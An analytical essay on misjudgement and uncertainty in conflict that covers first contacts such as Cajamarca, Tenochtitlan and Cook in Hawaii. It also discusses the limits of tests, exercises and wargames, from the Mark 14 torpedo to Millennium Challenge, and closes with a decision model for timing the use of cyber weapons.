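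On 10 May India hit several Pakistani air bases with BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile it had developed with Russia and that was new to war, despite Pakistan's Chinese-made air defences. Chinese equipment had looked impressive on the first night but looked less so on the last. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the BrahMos approaching Nur Khan air base carried a nuclear warhead.

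## First encounters between societies that did not know each other

Some societies have met without a shared understanding of what counts as an attack, a threat or an offer to talk. India and Pakistan have often misread each other, but each can recognise these acts. The bargaining models also assume that both sides can recognise an offer.

### Cajamarca, 1532

*Vision at Inca Cajamarca* puts Francisco Pizarro's force at 168 soldiers when he met a large Inca army in the highlands of Peru on 15 November 1532. The Inca ruler, Atahualpa, had just beaten his half-brother Huascar in a war for the throne. Several Spaniards later wrote that the captain Hernando de Soto rode his horse right up to Atahualpa that day to see whether he would flinch, and that Atahualpa did not.

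The next day Atahualpa entered the town square of Cajamarca on a litter. According to Portal (2019), a University of Texas magazine, some of his retinue carried slings, but the veterans of his army were still outside the town. Atahualpa saw no Spaniards and thought they might have fled, but his men found them hiding in the buildings around the square. He treated the Spaniards like disobedient subjects, summoning them and demanding compensation for the people they had killed and the goods they had taken on their way.

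From 1513, Spanish captains were supposed to read the Requirement aloud before they attacked. This text announced the Spanish monarchs' right to rule the New World, and some captains read it to trees and empty huts (Seed 1991, *Failing to Marvel*). At Cajamarca, the friar Vicente de Valverde presumably delivered this message through an interpreter. He also showed Atahualpa a religious book, which ended up on the ground. The Spaniards then charged, captured Atahualpa and killed many of his followers.

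Witnesses and descendants disagreed about the book. Pizarro's secretary, Francisco de Jerez, wrote in 1534 that Atahualpa threw it away arrogantly and did not marvel at the writing "like other Indians". Atahualpa's nephew Titu Cusi, who dictated his version in 1570, said that a Spaniard had first poured away a drink Atahualpa offered him in a golden cup. If both men were right, each side offered the other something sacred and took offence at how the other received it. Seed uses the accounts as evidence of what each narrator took for granted, such as Jerez's belief that writing ought to impress people who lacked it, and does not try to establish what happened.

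Atahualpa considered that the strangers might run away, but apparently not that so few men would attack a ruler with an army nearby. His error therefore looks more like unawareness than a bad estimate. The situation was unprecedented mainly for the Incas, since Pizarro could follow the example of Hernán Cortés, who had captured the Aztec ruler twelve years earlier. As a prisoner, Atahualpa quickly worked out what his captors wanted and offered to fill a room with gold in return for his freedom, but they took the gold and executed him in 1533.

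### Cortés and Moctezuma, 1519–21

Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 and marched inland with a few hundred men. In November the Aztec ruler, Moctezuma, let them into his capital, Tenochtitlan, a city of about a quarter of a million people. The inhabitants, the Mexica, drove the Spaniards out in the summer of 1520. Cortés returned with a large army of indigenous allies, and the city fell in August 1521.

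The best-known explanation for Moctezuma's welcome is that he took Cortés for the god Quetzalcoatl, returning from the east. In *The Conquest of America* (1982), the literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov developed a subtler version, arguing that the Spaniards won because they were better at reading and manipulating signs. In his account, the Spaniards were used to communicating with other people and asked what to do, whereas the Aztecs were used to communicating with the world through omens and ritual, and asked how they could know. He thought the Aztecs were bad at improvising and were paralysed by a belief that the Spaniards were gods.

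Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, objects that the evidence for this belief comes from long after the event.

| Written | Source | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| During the conquest | Cortés's letters to the king | No claim that anyone took him for a god |
| About 1541 | Motolinía, a friar who arrived in 1524 | The Mexicans first thought their god was coming, then that the Spaniards were many gods |
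| 1552 | Francisco López de Gómara, Cortés's former chaplain, who never visited Mexico | Crowds exclaim that the Spaniards are gods |
| 1550s and 1560s | The Florentine Codex, by the friar Bernardino de Sahagún and his Nahua students | Omens, a terrified Moctezuma, and Cortés as the returning Quetzalcoatl |

The old men Sahagún's students interviewed had probably fought in the war as young warriors. They could describe the battles, but they had not attended Moctezuma's private councils. The students came from the families of priests and nobles who had failed to foresee the invasion, so they had a motive to write that their elders had read the signs correctly. Townsend also points out that the only city to mount a concerted attack on Cortés on his way to the capital was Cholula, the one city where Quetzalcoatl was prominent.

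Speakers of Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, called the Spaniards *teotl*. The Spanish translated the word as "god", but it could also mean a powerful being, or a human who played a god in a ceremony. Nahuatl speakers normally described a person by home city or social role, and they could not place the newcomers by either. In one chronicle, Moctezuma sends sorcerers against the Spaniards, which made sense only against human enemies.

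Some first impressions lasted only days. Motolinía wrote that the first villagers to see a rider thought man and horse were a single creature, but soon saw their mistake and called the horses "deer". The people of Tlaxcala, old enemies of the Mexica, tested the Spaniards by fighting them. Cortés burned more than ten of their villages, and they then became his most important allies.

Cortés also had reasons to misrepresent what Moctezuma believed. He had left Cuba without the governor's permission, and the king could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war. Cortés's account, in which Moctezuma swore loyalty and his people then rebelled, met this requirement. Cortés claimed that he arrested Moctezuma within about a week of arriving. Townsend, drawing on the historian Francis Brooks, thinks the arrest came only in April 1520, when a rival Spanish force had landed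 and Cortés was desperate. Until then, the Mexica seem to have fed the Spaniards as honoured guests while watching everything they did. Restall (2016), in *Moses, Caesar, Hero, Anti-hero*, traces how Gómara built on Cortés's letters to create a heroic story that later historians repeated.

The Australian historian Inga Clendinnen likewise thought that the story of Moctezuma's paralysis was invented later, but in a 1991 article she described real misunderstandings on both sides. Moctezuma gave lavish gifts to display his wealth and superiority, but Cortés took them for bribes or signs of submission. Mexica warriors won honour by capturing opponents at close quarters and despised killing from a distance. During the final siege, Cortés expected the starving city to ask for terms and was baffled when the defenders kept refusing.

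In his later work, Restall argues that the Spaniards were the ones who failed to understand. According to Cañizares-Esguerra's review of *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, Restall claims that Moctezuma led the Spaniards to his capital to add them to his collection of curiosities, near his zoo and gardens. He also claims that the Tlaxcalans chose the route and planned a massacre at Cholula for their own reasons. This interpretation fits the fact that the Spaniards lived unharmed for five months in a city that could have starved them. But Moctezuma left no account of his reasons, so Restall, like Todorov, has to infer them from Moctezuma's actions and what others wrote.

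Todorov returned to the question in *The Morality of Conquest*, asking why strange faces and customs, if they paralysed the Aztecs, did not also paralyse the Spaniards. He thought the Spaniards had undeniably adapted faster psychologically, and that this reflected the kind of society they came from. Experience is a simpler explanation. By 1519 Spaniards had been meeting, fighting and ruling unfamiliar peoples in the Caribbean for 27 years, and Cortés had lived there since 1504, whereas the Mexica had known of the Spaniards for perhaps two years.

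### The New Guinea highlands

Historians have no indigenous account written during the war in Mexico, but they do have memories from both sides of first contact in the New Guinea highlands. In May 1930 two Australian gold prospectors, Michael Leahy and Michael Dwyer, led an expedition into the interior. About a million people lived there, though outsiders thought it was empty. Leahy kept diaries, and on later expeditions he also took photographs and shot film. About fifty years later the Australian film-makers Bob Connolly and Robin Anderson interviewed surviving prospectors and highlanders for their film and book *First Contact*.

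Many highlanders had thought they were the only people in the world. Extracts in Roberts's anthology *Points Unknown* (2000) describe how they explained the visitors through their belief in spirits. Some recognised the pale strangers and their carriers as dead fathers, brothers or sons. According to the World Rainforest Movement's *First contact in Papua New Guinea*, others took them for beings from the sky who might be evil.

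The highlanders then looked for evidence of whether the strangers ate, slept and defecated, because people wrapped so completely in cloth seemed to have no bodily wastes. One man hid and watched the visitors go to their screened latrine, and other men inspected it after the visitors had left. "Their skin might be different," Kirupano Eza'e remembered them concluding, but their excrement smelled as bad as anyone's. This was a good test because it could have turned out either way and took little effort.

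The prospectors did less to test their own assumptions. They shot a pig to show what guns could do, and Dwyer took out his false teeth to scatter crowds. When warriors blocked their path, they sometimes shot their way through instead of turning back. Because they had rifles and the highlanders had bows, misjudging the other side was much less dangerous for them. In the World Rainforest Movement's account, the prospectors took their better technology as proof of moral superiority and never considered that the highlanders might have their own reasons for barring the way.

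These memories have weaknesses too. Most of the surviving highlanders had been children or teenagers in the 1930s (mindstalk, 2016, notes on *First Contact*), and by the time they spoke to the film-makers they knew what had followed. The remembered encounters are also a selection. Savage Minds' *What counts as 'first contact'?* (2008) describes two other prospectors, the Fox brothers, who travelled secretly, took food without paying and shot people who got in their way. The brothers hid what they had done, and it came to light mainly because researchers later interviewed people who had met them.

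### Captain Cook and the god Lono

The highlanders interpreted strangers through their religion, but they also looked for physical evidence by checking a latrine. Anthropologists have argued for decades about which kind of reasoning matters more, mostly using the death of the British explorer James Cook in Hawaii. Cook anchored in Kealakekua Bay in January 1779, during the Makahiki, a yearly festival of the god Lono. Hawaiians called him Lono, wrapped him in red cloth and gave him food. He left in early February, but a broken mast forced him back on the 11th. Three days later someone stole one of his boats. Cook went ashore to hold the king hostage until he got the boat back, and a crowd killed him.

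Marshall Sahlins, in works such as *Captain Cook at Hawaii* (1989), argued that Hawaiians received Cook as a form of the god Lono. Cook's first visit fitted the festival calendar, but he returned when Lono should have been gone and the king's power was reviving. Sahlins, who wrote that different cultures have different rationalities, held that the killing of Cook was not planned but made sense within this ritual order.

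The Sri Lankan anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere replied in 1992 that the idea of natives worshipping a European was a European myth. He thought Hawaiians had as much "practical rationality" as anyone, meaning they weighed problems by practical criteria. On his reading, they gave Cook the title of a chief named Lono.

Borofsky (1997), in *Cook, Lono, Obeyesekere, and Sahlins*, finds serious faults in Obeyesekere's use of evidence. Both men agree that the British did not describe other Polynesians as taking Cook for a god. If the British had simply been repeating a European myth, they should have told the same story elsewhere. Borofsky also doubts that the Hawaiians held a single view. Lono's priests honoured Cook throughout and supplied his men generously, while the warrior chiefs looked after their own interests. Commoners lay face down before him, but chiefs did not. Hawaiians believed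 some chiefs had divine qualities, so seeing Cook as a chief named Lono was not clearly different from seeing him as a form of the god.

The two theories are easier to combine than the dispute over them suggests. People used local categories to make a first guess about who the strangers were, and could revise it through practical experience. Sahlins himself wrote that nothing guarantees that events will fit the categories people bring to them.

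Cook also relied on a familiar pattern. On other Pacific islands he had taken chiefs hostage to recover stolen property, and it had usually worked. Cortés and Pizarro also seized kings, and survived long enough to profit. Cook died trying this method, although he was among the most experienced men in the world at meeting unfamiliar peoples and his own record seemed to support it.

### An unarmed visitor

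Strangers can misunderstand each other for a long time without fighting. In September 1871 the Russian naturalist Nikolai Miklouho-Maclay landed on the north-east coast of New Guinea, intending to live there and study the inhabitants. His account, reprinted in Far Outliers' *Russian–Papuan First Encounter, 1871* (2015), describes his first meeting with eight men, four of whom looked ill. Some carried stone axes or bows almost as tall as themselves.

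Soon afterwards he walked into a village without his revolver, reasoning that a gun would not save him and might tempt him to do something foolish. Men shot arrows close to his face and waved spears at him. According to his diary, he asked with gestures for a place to rest, lay down on a mat and slept for about two hours. He stayed in the area for more than a year, and some villagers came to believe he was from the moon.

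Both sides were wrong about much, but their misunderstandings did little harm. Miklouho-Maclay had two servants, no means of conquering anyone, and no interest in gold or land, so the villagers could keep testing him at little risk. They also controlled how the encounter would go, which the highlanders of the 1930s did not. However, most of the evidence for his success comes from him, and we would have no diary of the encounter from an unarmed visitor whom villagers killed at the first meeting.

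### Disease, allies and weapons

Misunderstanding explains less of the Spanish conquests than the old stories suggest. When the Mexica lost Tenochtitlan in 1521, they no longer had any illusions about who the Spaniards were. They had already observed them at close range, driven them out of the city, and killed between 400 and 600 of them during the retreat, along with at least a thousand of their Tlaxcalan allies.

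Townsend attributes the Spanish victory mostly to technology. Indigenous archers could shoot six times as fast as a Spaniard with a gun, but metal armour stopped most of the arrows, while crossbow bolts and bullets cut through cotton armour. A few horses could turn a desperate fight into a rout. On the lake around Tenochtitlan, Cortés's brigantines (small warships) sank many canoes. He recorded the first death among his own men several weeks into the campaign against the capital.

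A few hundred Spaniards could not have taken Tenochtitlan without the thousands of allies who fought beside them. Cañizares-Esguerra reports Restall's view that the siege was largely a war among Nahua factions, which Cortés's captains did not control. Townsend accepts that the allies were essential but thinks they stayed because they had seen what Spanish weapons could do and knew that more ships could come. The two explanations support each other, since local rivalries gave the Tlaxcalans a reason to fight the Mexica, and Spanish weapons improved their chance of winning.

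Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed many of its people. Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Conquest of Mexico* ranks European viruses above guns and steel as a cause of the Spanish victory. Townsend doubts that disease decided the war, because it weakened the Spaniards' allies too. In Peru, Atahualpa's father, Huayna Capac, died in the 1520s, possibly in an epidemic that had spread ahead of the Europeans, and his death led to the civil war. Many of Huascar's supporters and several conquered peoples then sided with the Spaniards.

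Misunderstanding probably mattered most at Cajamarca, where it helps explain why Atahualpa left his best troops outside the town. But Inca institutions also did much to shape what followed. The French philosopher Montesquieu, whom Todorov quotes, thought Atahualpa's generals could have saved the empire if they had obeyed him less after his capture.

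## What peacetime tests, exercises and wargames can show

A government that expects a war can rehearse parts of it, but every method of rehearsal replaces something real with a substitute. A component test uses a real part on a bench. A live-fire test uses the whole weapon, including its explosive, on a real target that does not fight back. In a free-play exercise, real crews manoeuvre against people who are trying to beat them, but nobody shoots to kill. In a wargame only the players' decisions are real, and rules or a computer determine what happens to their forces.

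### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 submarine torpedo had passed many tests by the time the United States entered the Second World War, but it did not work properly. The Naval Torpedo Station in Newport, Rhode Island, designed it in the 1930s on a research budget of about $50,000 a year, according to the Naval Undersea Museum. Milford (1996), in *U.S. Navy Torpedoes (part two)*, counts only eleven torpedoes that American forces had fired at enemy vessels before that war. American submarines fired 66 in December 1941 alone.

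Each torpedo cost about $10,000, so the Navy avoided destroying them. According to Cox (2017) in *H-008-3*, it never tested a production torpedo against an actual target before the war. Practice torpedoes carried a dummy head and passed beneath the target ship, so the Navy could reuse both the torpedo and the ship. The warhead's trigger, the Mark 6 exploder, was supposed to sense a ship's effect on the earth's magnetic field and go off under the keel. An early version sank a submarine hulk in May 1926, but nobody made another destructive test of the magnetic exploder before the war, according to *Torpedoes*, the official history of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance.

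The Mark 14 had three separate faults. First, it ran about 10 feet too deep. Its depth gear measured water pressure near the tail, where water rushing past the hull lowers the pressure, so the gear steered the torpedo down until the reading matched the setting. Newport checked the depth with a recorder that also measured pressure, at a spot where the flow lowered it by almost the same amount, so both instruments gave nearly the same wrong depth. Testing the recorder in still water did not reveal the error, which appeared only at speed. Real warheads were also heavier than the dummy ones used in tests.

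Some evidence did point to the fault. Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets to check their depth, but when the nets showed a different depth from the recorder, its testers trusted the recorder. In 1938, practice torpedoes fired off California in 90 feet of water surfaced with mud on their heads, but the Bureau's investigator suspected poor maintenance or rough handling. The rule for bounding the failure rate after a run of flawless tests is valid only if testers can recognise a failure, which Newport's testers could not.

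The second fault was in the magnetic exploder, which often went off too early. It worked best where the earth's magnetic field is steep, as at Newport, and less well in the lower latitudes where many American submarines fought. The third was in the exploder's contact mechanism, which was supposed to fire when the torpedo struck a hull. It had worked in a 33-knot torpedo, but at the Mark 14's 46 knots the forces on impact nearly doubled and could bend the pins that guided the firing mechanism. Milford explains that a right-angled hit was the most likely to fail, while a glancing one often worked.

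Each fault hid the next. Suppose that 80 of every 100 well-aimed torpedoes run too deep to touch the hull, and that half of all contact exploders fail. Of the 20 torpedoes that hit, 10 will explode and 10 will be duds. If the Navy corrects the depth, all 100 will hit and 50 will be duds, so someone who counts duds may conclude that the repair damaged the exploders.

US torpedoes in the Pacific had similar problems. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had submarines fire through fishing nets in Australia, and in August the Bureau of Ordnance accepted that the torpedoes ran 10 feet deeper than set. Premature explosions then became obvious. In the summer of 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, ordered his ships to switch off the magnetic feature (Cox dates the order to 24 June, *Torpedoes* to 24 July). That left captains dependent on the contact mechanism, and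 the full number of duds became clear. The submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a large tanker and claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvos exploded. Lockwood's men then fired torpedoes at a Hawaiian cliff, dropped dummy warheads onto steel plates, and found that a lighter firing pin solved the problem. By January 1944, 25 months after Pearl Harbor, the torpedo was reliable.

The Bureau at first blamed the captains, and wartime statistics seemed to support this. A mid-1943 report listed only nine contact failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes, but a premature explosion can look like a hit through a periscope.

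Uncertainty about these faults was reducible. Tests using nets, a cliff and a steel plate were enough to expose two of them without an enemy. Japan fired live torpedoes at target ships before the war, and its long-range Type 93 worked reliably from the start.

### Nuclear warheads without explosive tests

The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, after conducting more than 1,000. Its weapons laboratories now assess ageing warheads by taking some apart, testing the components, and running computer models checked against data from the old explosions. They also experiment on plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The laboratory directors report on the arsenal every year.

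There are good reasons to trust the laboratories' work. No opponent can change how plutonium behaves, and the laboratories mostly have to estimate how ageing or small alterations affect designs that have already exploded as intended in full tests. The Mark 14 torpedo had no comparable test record. The laboratories can also partly check their inspections, experiments and models against each other, whereas Newport's two pressure gauges shared an error.

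Paul Robinson, a former director of Sandia National Laboratories, said at a panel in 2012 that "to live without testing is to live with uncertainty," Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He thought the uncertainty would grow as warheads aged, and worried that spies might get into the computer codes used to design them. Test explosions of stockpiled warheads had once been a safeguard against sabotage.

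The most serious risk is a flaw that every warhead of one type shares. If 100 warheads each have a separate 10 per cent chance of failing, about 90 will work. If instead there is a 10 per cent chance that one hidden flaw disables them all, the average is still 90, but either all of them will work or none will. Keeping several designs reduces this risk. Deterrence can also work despite some doubt about the warheads, because an enemy would have to be very confident that they would fail before risking an attack.

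### Working equipment and untrained crews

On the night of 8–9 August 1942, eight Japanese warships attacked 17 Allied ships off Savo Island, near Guadalcanal. Fifteen of the Allied ships had radar that could in principle detect a warship at about 19,000 yards or more. The Japanese had none, yet they sank four heavy cruisers and lost no ships. In November 1943, off Cape Saint George, five American destroyers with similar radar sank three of five Japanese destroyers and suffered no damage.

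Severini and Biddle (2026) attribute the reversal mainly to training, organisation and command. At Savo Island many crews did not yet know how to use their radar, and the ships were too far apart to support each other. Other things had also changed by 1943. The Americans at Cape Saint George knew the Japanese were coming and lay in wait, and they won mainly with torpedoes, which probably had improved detonators by then.

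Realistic night exercises might have revealed the problem at Savo Island, though bench tests of a radar set could not have. The Japanese navy had trained hard at night for years despite the danger. According to Cox, the US Navy severely cut back such training after seven destroyers ran aground in the dark in 1923.

### The American games between the wars

The US Naval War College in Newport ran 136 strategic wargames between the world wars, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's blog. Officers studying there commanded imaginary fleets, usually against Japan. From 1923 to 1940 the Navy also held 21 major exercises at sea, called Fleet Problems, in which parts of the fleet fought mock battles (The Tides of History, 2020).

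In 1960 Nimitz said officers had played out the war with Japan in these games in so many ways that nothing in it had surprised them, "absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics towards the end of the war". In *Winning a Future War*, the naval analyst Norman Friedman (2018) argues that gaming contributed enormously, and perhaps decisively, to the Navy's shift from battleships to aircraft carriers. His best example, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, is a month-long game in 1933. An evaluator's comments on it led the head of the Navy to revise the plan for a Pacific war, and the Navy carried out the new plan in 1943–45.

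Nimitz was exaggerating, however. Hanley (2017), in *Planning for the Kamikazes*, quotes a list by the naval tactician Wayne Hughes of what the games failed to predict:

- the long campaign in the Solomon Islands
- the advance on Japan by two routes at once
- the replacement of battleships by carriers
- the build-up of supply ships
- how inferior the American fleet would be for most of 1942.

The Navy also misjudged its submarines. Planners intended them to attack warships, and in 1936 the fleet's commander said that none would raid enemy trade early in a war. The Navy ordered them to do so on the day of the Pearl Harbor attack. Lieutenant Brent Powers says that peacetime training had exaggerated the danger from aircraft and escorts, which made many captains too cautious. The Navy took almost two years to replace the overcautious captains and fix the torpedoes.

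The Navy sometimes did not act on useful warnings from the games. Powers notes that the games had shown how effective night attacks could be. But the fleet practised night fighting as part of one great battle, and was not ready for the sudden close-range fights off Guadalcanal.

Wargames in Newport could not have exposed the faults in the torpedoes being built nearby, because the rules reflected the Navy's latest estimates of what each side's weapons could do. Any error in those estimates became part of the game. The estimates could also be wrong about Japanese weapons. American intelligence learned of the Type 93 torpedo's range and speed in 1940, but the Bureau of Ordnance did not believe the report.

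Jon Scott Logel, who teaches at the college, claims more modestly in a Hoover Institution essay that the games gave officers "habits of mind" that helped them adapt to the war, though he thinks the games did not predict it. This is plausible but hard to test, because nearly every American admiral had attended the college and there are few others to compare them with. Friedman offers a rough comparison with Britain, whose naval college held one game per course and gave a single lecture on naval aviation. The Royal Navy had a less distinguished record with carriers, but the two navies differed in many other ways.

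### Millennium Challenge 2002

A game can produce a surprise only if its organisers allow one. In summer 2002 the US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise (National Security Archive (2024)). It pitted American forces, with the equipment they expected to have in five years, against an unnamed enemy. About 13,500 people took part, mostly from command posts (U.S. Naval Institute (2002)). Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side, called Red.

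OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail* recounts that Van Riper attacked first, with patrol boats and converted civilian craft, when a fleet of 16 American ships sailed into the Persian Gulf. The simulated attack sank much of the fleet, but the controllers refloated it and carried on. By Van Riper's account, they also made his Red force turn on its air-defence radars so that the Americans could destroy them, and would not let it shoot down aircraft carrying troops. Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* reports that the command admitted in its own review that it had constrained Red to secure an American win. The American side still missed some of its goals.

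There was a reasonable case for refloating the ships, since thousands of people still had other things to practise. A simulated sinking is also weak evidence that small boats could sink a real fleet, because it depends on how the computer or the umpires calculate damage. But the organisers had set out to test a new concept for fighting. Van Riper's report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002), which the Pentagon released in part in 2024, shows that their definition of success included revising that concept. By that definition, losing the simulated fleet could have been a useful result.

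Japanese officers made a similar mistake before the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which the Americans sank four Japanese carriers. When the officers rehearsed the operation in a wargame, they lost several carriers, but the umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending the planners.

### Wargames as data

Van Riper's attack showed that an enemy could try such a move, but not how likely a real enemy would be to do so, since another Red commander might have acted differently. Hanley points out that most Pentagon games last a day to a week and follow essentially one course of action. He proposes collecting the records of many games about the same crisis and analysing them together. In his view, the main obstacle is the analytical culture of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which their many contractors reinforce. Secrecy and commercial confidentiality also stop institutions from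 sharing the details of their games.

Researchers who can repeat a game can turn it into an experiment by changing one feature and randomly assigning teams to the two versions. Suppose 40 teams play the same crisis, and for half of them the opponent has an untested missile. If 12 of those 20 teams attack, compared with 6 of the other 20, the missile seems to raise the chance of an attack by 30 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 59 points. With five people on each team, researchers would need 200 players to learn that the missile probably makes an attack more likely, and they would still learn very little about how much.

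Repeating a game also does not establish whether the players act like the people they represent. Random assignment makes the two groups of teams comparable with each other, but it does not make students, or even retired generals, comparable with a president in a crisis. In American naval games, intelligence specialists usually play the adversary. Their moves reflect what Americans expect that adversary to do, so more games will only measure this expectation more precisely.

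In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) still think games are valuable for studying nuclear war, which has no real cases to study. They are interested in how players reason as well as what they choose, including which intelligence players ignore and whether working in a team makes them more aggressive. Such patterns may carry over to real officials better than the rate at which players attack. Players also face consequences within the game, which may make their choices more realistic than survey answers. Panda and Reddie reject games between AI models as a substitute because those games provide data about the models.

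### Armed forces without recent combat

China last fought a major war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam, so its current forces have not been tested in one. It now has more warships than the United States, and RAND, an American research organisation, ranks the quality of its ships, submarines and stealth aircraft second only to America's.

Heath (2025), in *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness*, a RAND paper, argues that China's armed forces would perform worse than their equipment suggests, mainly because he thinks they exist above all to keep the Communist Party in power. Asia Times (2025) lists the resulting weaknesses as promotion for loyalty, time spent on ideological training, and centralised decisions that make it hard to adapt in battle. It also cites lack of combat experience as a limit.

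Heath acknowledges that Chinese forces often inflict severe losses on the Americans in wargames about Taiwan. This does not contradict his argument, because designers can give a ship its real range and firepower but have to guess how well the crew would use them. A game of the Battle of Savo Island, which the Allies lost, would probably have predicted an Allied victory if it had been based only on numbers, guns and radar.

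Firstpost, an Indian news site, objects that the RAND paper omits the 2020 Ladakh crisis, in which Chinese and Indian troops confronted each other on their Himalayan border. At least 20 Indian and four Chinese soldiers died in the deadliest clash, which was fought with clubs and stones. The crisis is good evidence that China will send troops to a disputed border and accept casualties. It provides little evidence of how China's navy or missile forces would perform, since the fighting was hand to hand.

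Inexperience is a weaker argument when the rival also has little relevant experience. Severini and Biddle expect American crews to be more skilled than Chinese ones, but note that naval combat has been rare since 1945. American forces have fought often since 1979, mostly against much weaker opponents. The US Navy has recently revived its Fleet Problem exercises. CIMSEC's *The Navy’s New Fleet Problem Experiments and Stunning Revelations of Military Failure* suggests that if the Navy's unit leaders were asked how to fight modern enemy warships, their answers would have little in common.

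Chinese leaders may not know how good their forces are either. If officers win promotion through loyalty, they have reason to hide poor results, and leaders could become more confident than the evidence warrants. In *The Truth Behind Chinese Military With Timothy Heath and John Gordon* (January 2026), an interview with George Mason University, Heath said China was building capabilities it could use against Taiwan but was not preparing to start a war. Tests of China's forces cannot settle whether this judgement about its intentions is right.

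The methods differ in which unknowns they can narrow:

| Method | How the weapon performs | How well one's own side uses it | How the opponent responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component tests | A good deal, if independent instruments check the results | Not at all | Not at all |
| Live-fire tests | Most, for similar targets and conditions | A little | Only for defences that the testers copy |
| Exercises with a free opponent | A little, since they simulate most weapon effects | A good deal | Partly, through an opponent who usually comes from one's own forces |
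| A single wargame | Not at all, because the rules assume it | Partly, by exposing gaps in plans | It reveals possible moves, but not how likely they are |
| Repeated wargames with controls | Not at all | Partly, by showing what changes players' decisions | How people like the players tend to respond |

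## Cyber weapons before and after wartime use

The US Navy could expose the Mark 14 torpedo's faults by firing it through a fishing net and at a cliff, because a torpedo meets much the same conditions against any steel ship. A cyber weapon often works against only one target, because it depends on a flaw in the software the target runs and on how the owner has set up the machines. An attacker can rehearse on a copy of the target, but has to guess at whatever it could not observe, and the copy goes out of date when the owner changes something. CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War* points out that much cyber conflict takes place on commercial networks, where routine patches can dislodge or distort an attacker's code. The only fully realistic test is on the target itself, and defenders who notice it may repair the flaw.

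### Stealth and persistence

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) analyzes when the owner of a cyber weapon should use it. It defines a weapon's *stealth* as the probability that the weapon will still be usable next year if its owner uses it now, and its *persistence* as the same probability if the owner holds it back. Both depend on the target as well as the weapon, since vigilant defenders repair flaws sooner.

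In their model, the stakes change from year to year. The owner knows the current stakes and how often high stakes occur, but not when they will next occur. Its best policy is to choose a threshold *T* and use the weapon whenever the stakes, *s*, reach it. If *G*(*T*) is the average gain on those occasions, *w* the discount on next year's gains, *S* stealth and *P* persistence, the weapon's value is

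V = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × [*G*(*T*) + *wS*V] + [1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)] × *wP*V

The first part covers years when the owner uses the weapon, and the second covers years when it waits. Solving for V gives

V = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *G*(*T*) / [1 − *wP* + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *w*(*P* − *S*)]

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, the discount is 0.9 and stealth is 0.2. With a threshold of 4, the owner uses the weapon in half of all years and gains 5 on average each time. If persistence is 0.9, the value is 2.5 / (0.19 + 0.315) = 4.95.

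| Threshold | Value at persistence 0.9 | Value at persistence 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.39 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 4.58 | 2.41 |
| 4 | **4.95** | 3.23 |
| 3 | 4.92 | 3.80 |
| 2 | 4.66 | 4.14 |
| 1 | 4.27 | **4.27** |

The owner of the durable weapon should wait for stakes of at least 4, but the owner of the perishable one should use it at once, however low the stakes, because it will probably be useless next year. This *use-it-or-lose-it* pressure can appear suddenly in a crisis, since a government that fears an attack may disconnect or repair its systems. The attacker then has a reason to act over lower stakes than it otherwise would.

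High stealth also favours early use, because the owner can expect to still have the weapon afterwards. In Axelrod and Iliev's figures for a persistence of 0.8, the best threshold for use falls from 3 to 1 as stealth rises from 0.1 to 0.7. Rare but very high stakes favour waiting. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner of the durable weapon should wait until the stakes are 16 or 32.

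Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Stuxnet relied on four flaws that the software's makers did not know about, so its persistence was probably low. If each flaw had an independent 90 per cent chance of lasting a year, the chance of all four lasting would be only 66 per cent. The worm was also hard to detect and went unnoticed for 17 months. Low persistence and good stealth both favour early use, and the attackers apparently used it early. But Axelrod and Iliev estimated both qualities after the event, so this is a weak test of the model. The worm was revealed to the world when it escaped from the plant, which they think the attackers probably did not expect. This looks like a case of unawareness, which no choice of threshold protects against.

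### Doubt, trials and spying

The owner of an unused weapon may doubt that it works. If each use has an even chance of working, every expected gain is half as large, so every value in the table halves and the best thresholds stay at 4 and 1. The doubt makes the weapon less valuable but gives its owner no added reason to wait for a better occasion to use it.

The answer changes if using the weapon harms its owner, for example through retaliation, whether or not the weapon works. Suppose this harm equals 2. The best threshold for the durable weapon is still 4 if the weapon is reliable but rises to 5 if it works only half the time. For the perishable weapon, the threshold rises from 1 to 3 if the weapon is reliable and to 5 if it works only half the time. Doubt about reliability can therefore restrain even the owner of a perishable weapon, if the owner fears the consequences of using it.

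Trying the durable weapon on its real target would show whether it works, but if the trial is as conspicuous as an attack, the owner would lose more than half of the weapon's total value. Left alone, the weapon carries an expected value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 4.95 = 4.0 into the next year. After such a trial, that falls to 0.9 × 0.2 × 4.95 = 0.9. If use carries no penalty, the result of the trial would not change the threshold. A commander who wants to send aircraft past a radar that the weapon is supposed to disable has a much greater need to know whether it works.

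Access to an enemy's network is also useful for spying, and an attack may end that access. Suppose access yields intelligence worth 2 in each year without an attack. At a persistence of 0.3, the best threshold rises from 1 to 3. At 0.9, the owner should never attack. Spying for as long as the access lasts is worth 2 / 0.19 = 10.5, compared with 9.0 for the best policy that includes an attack.

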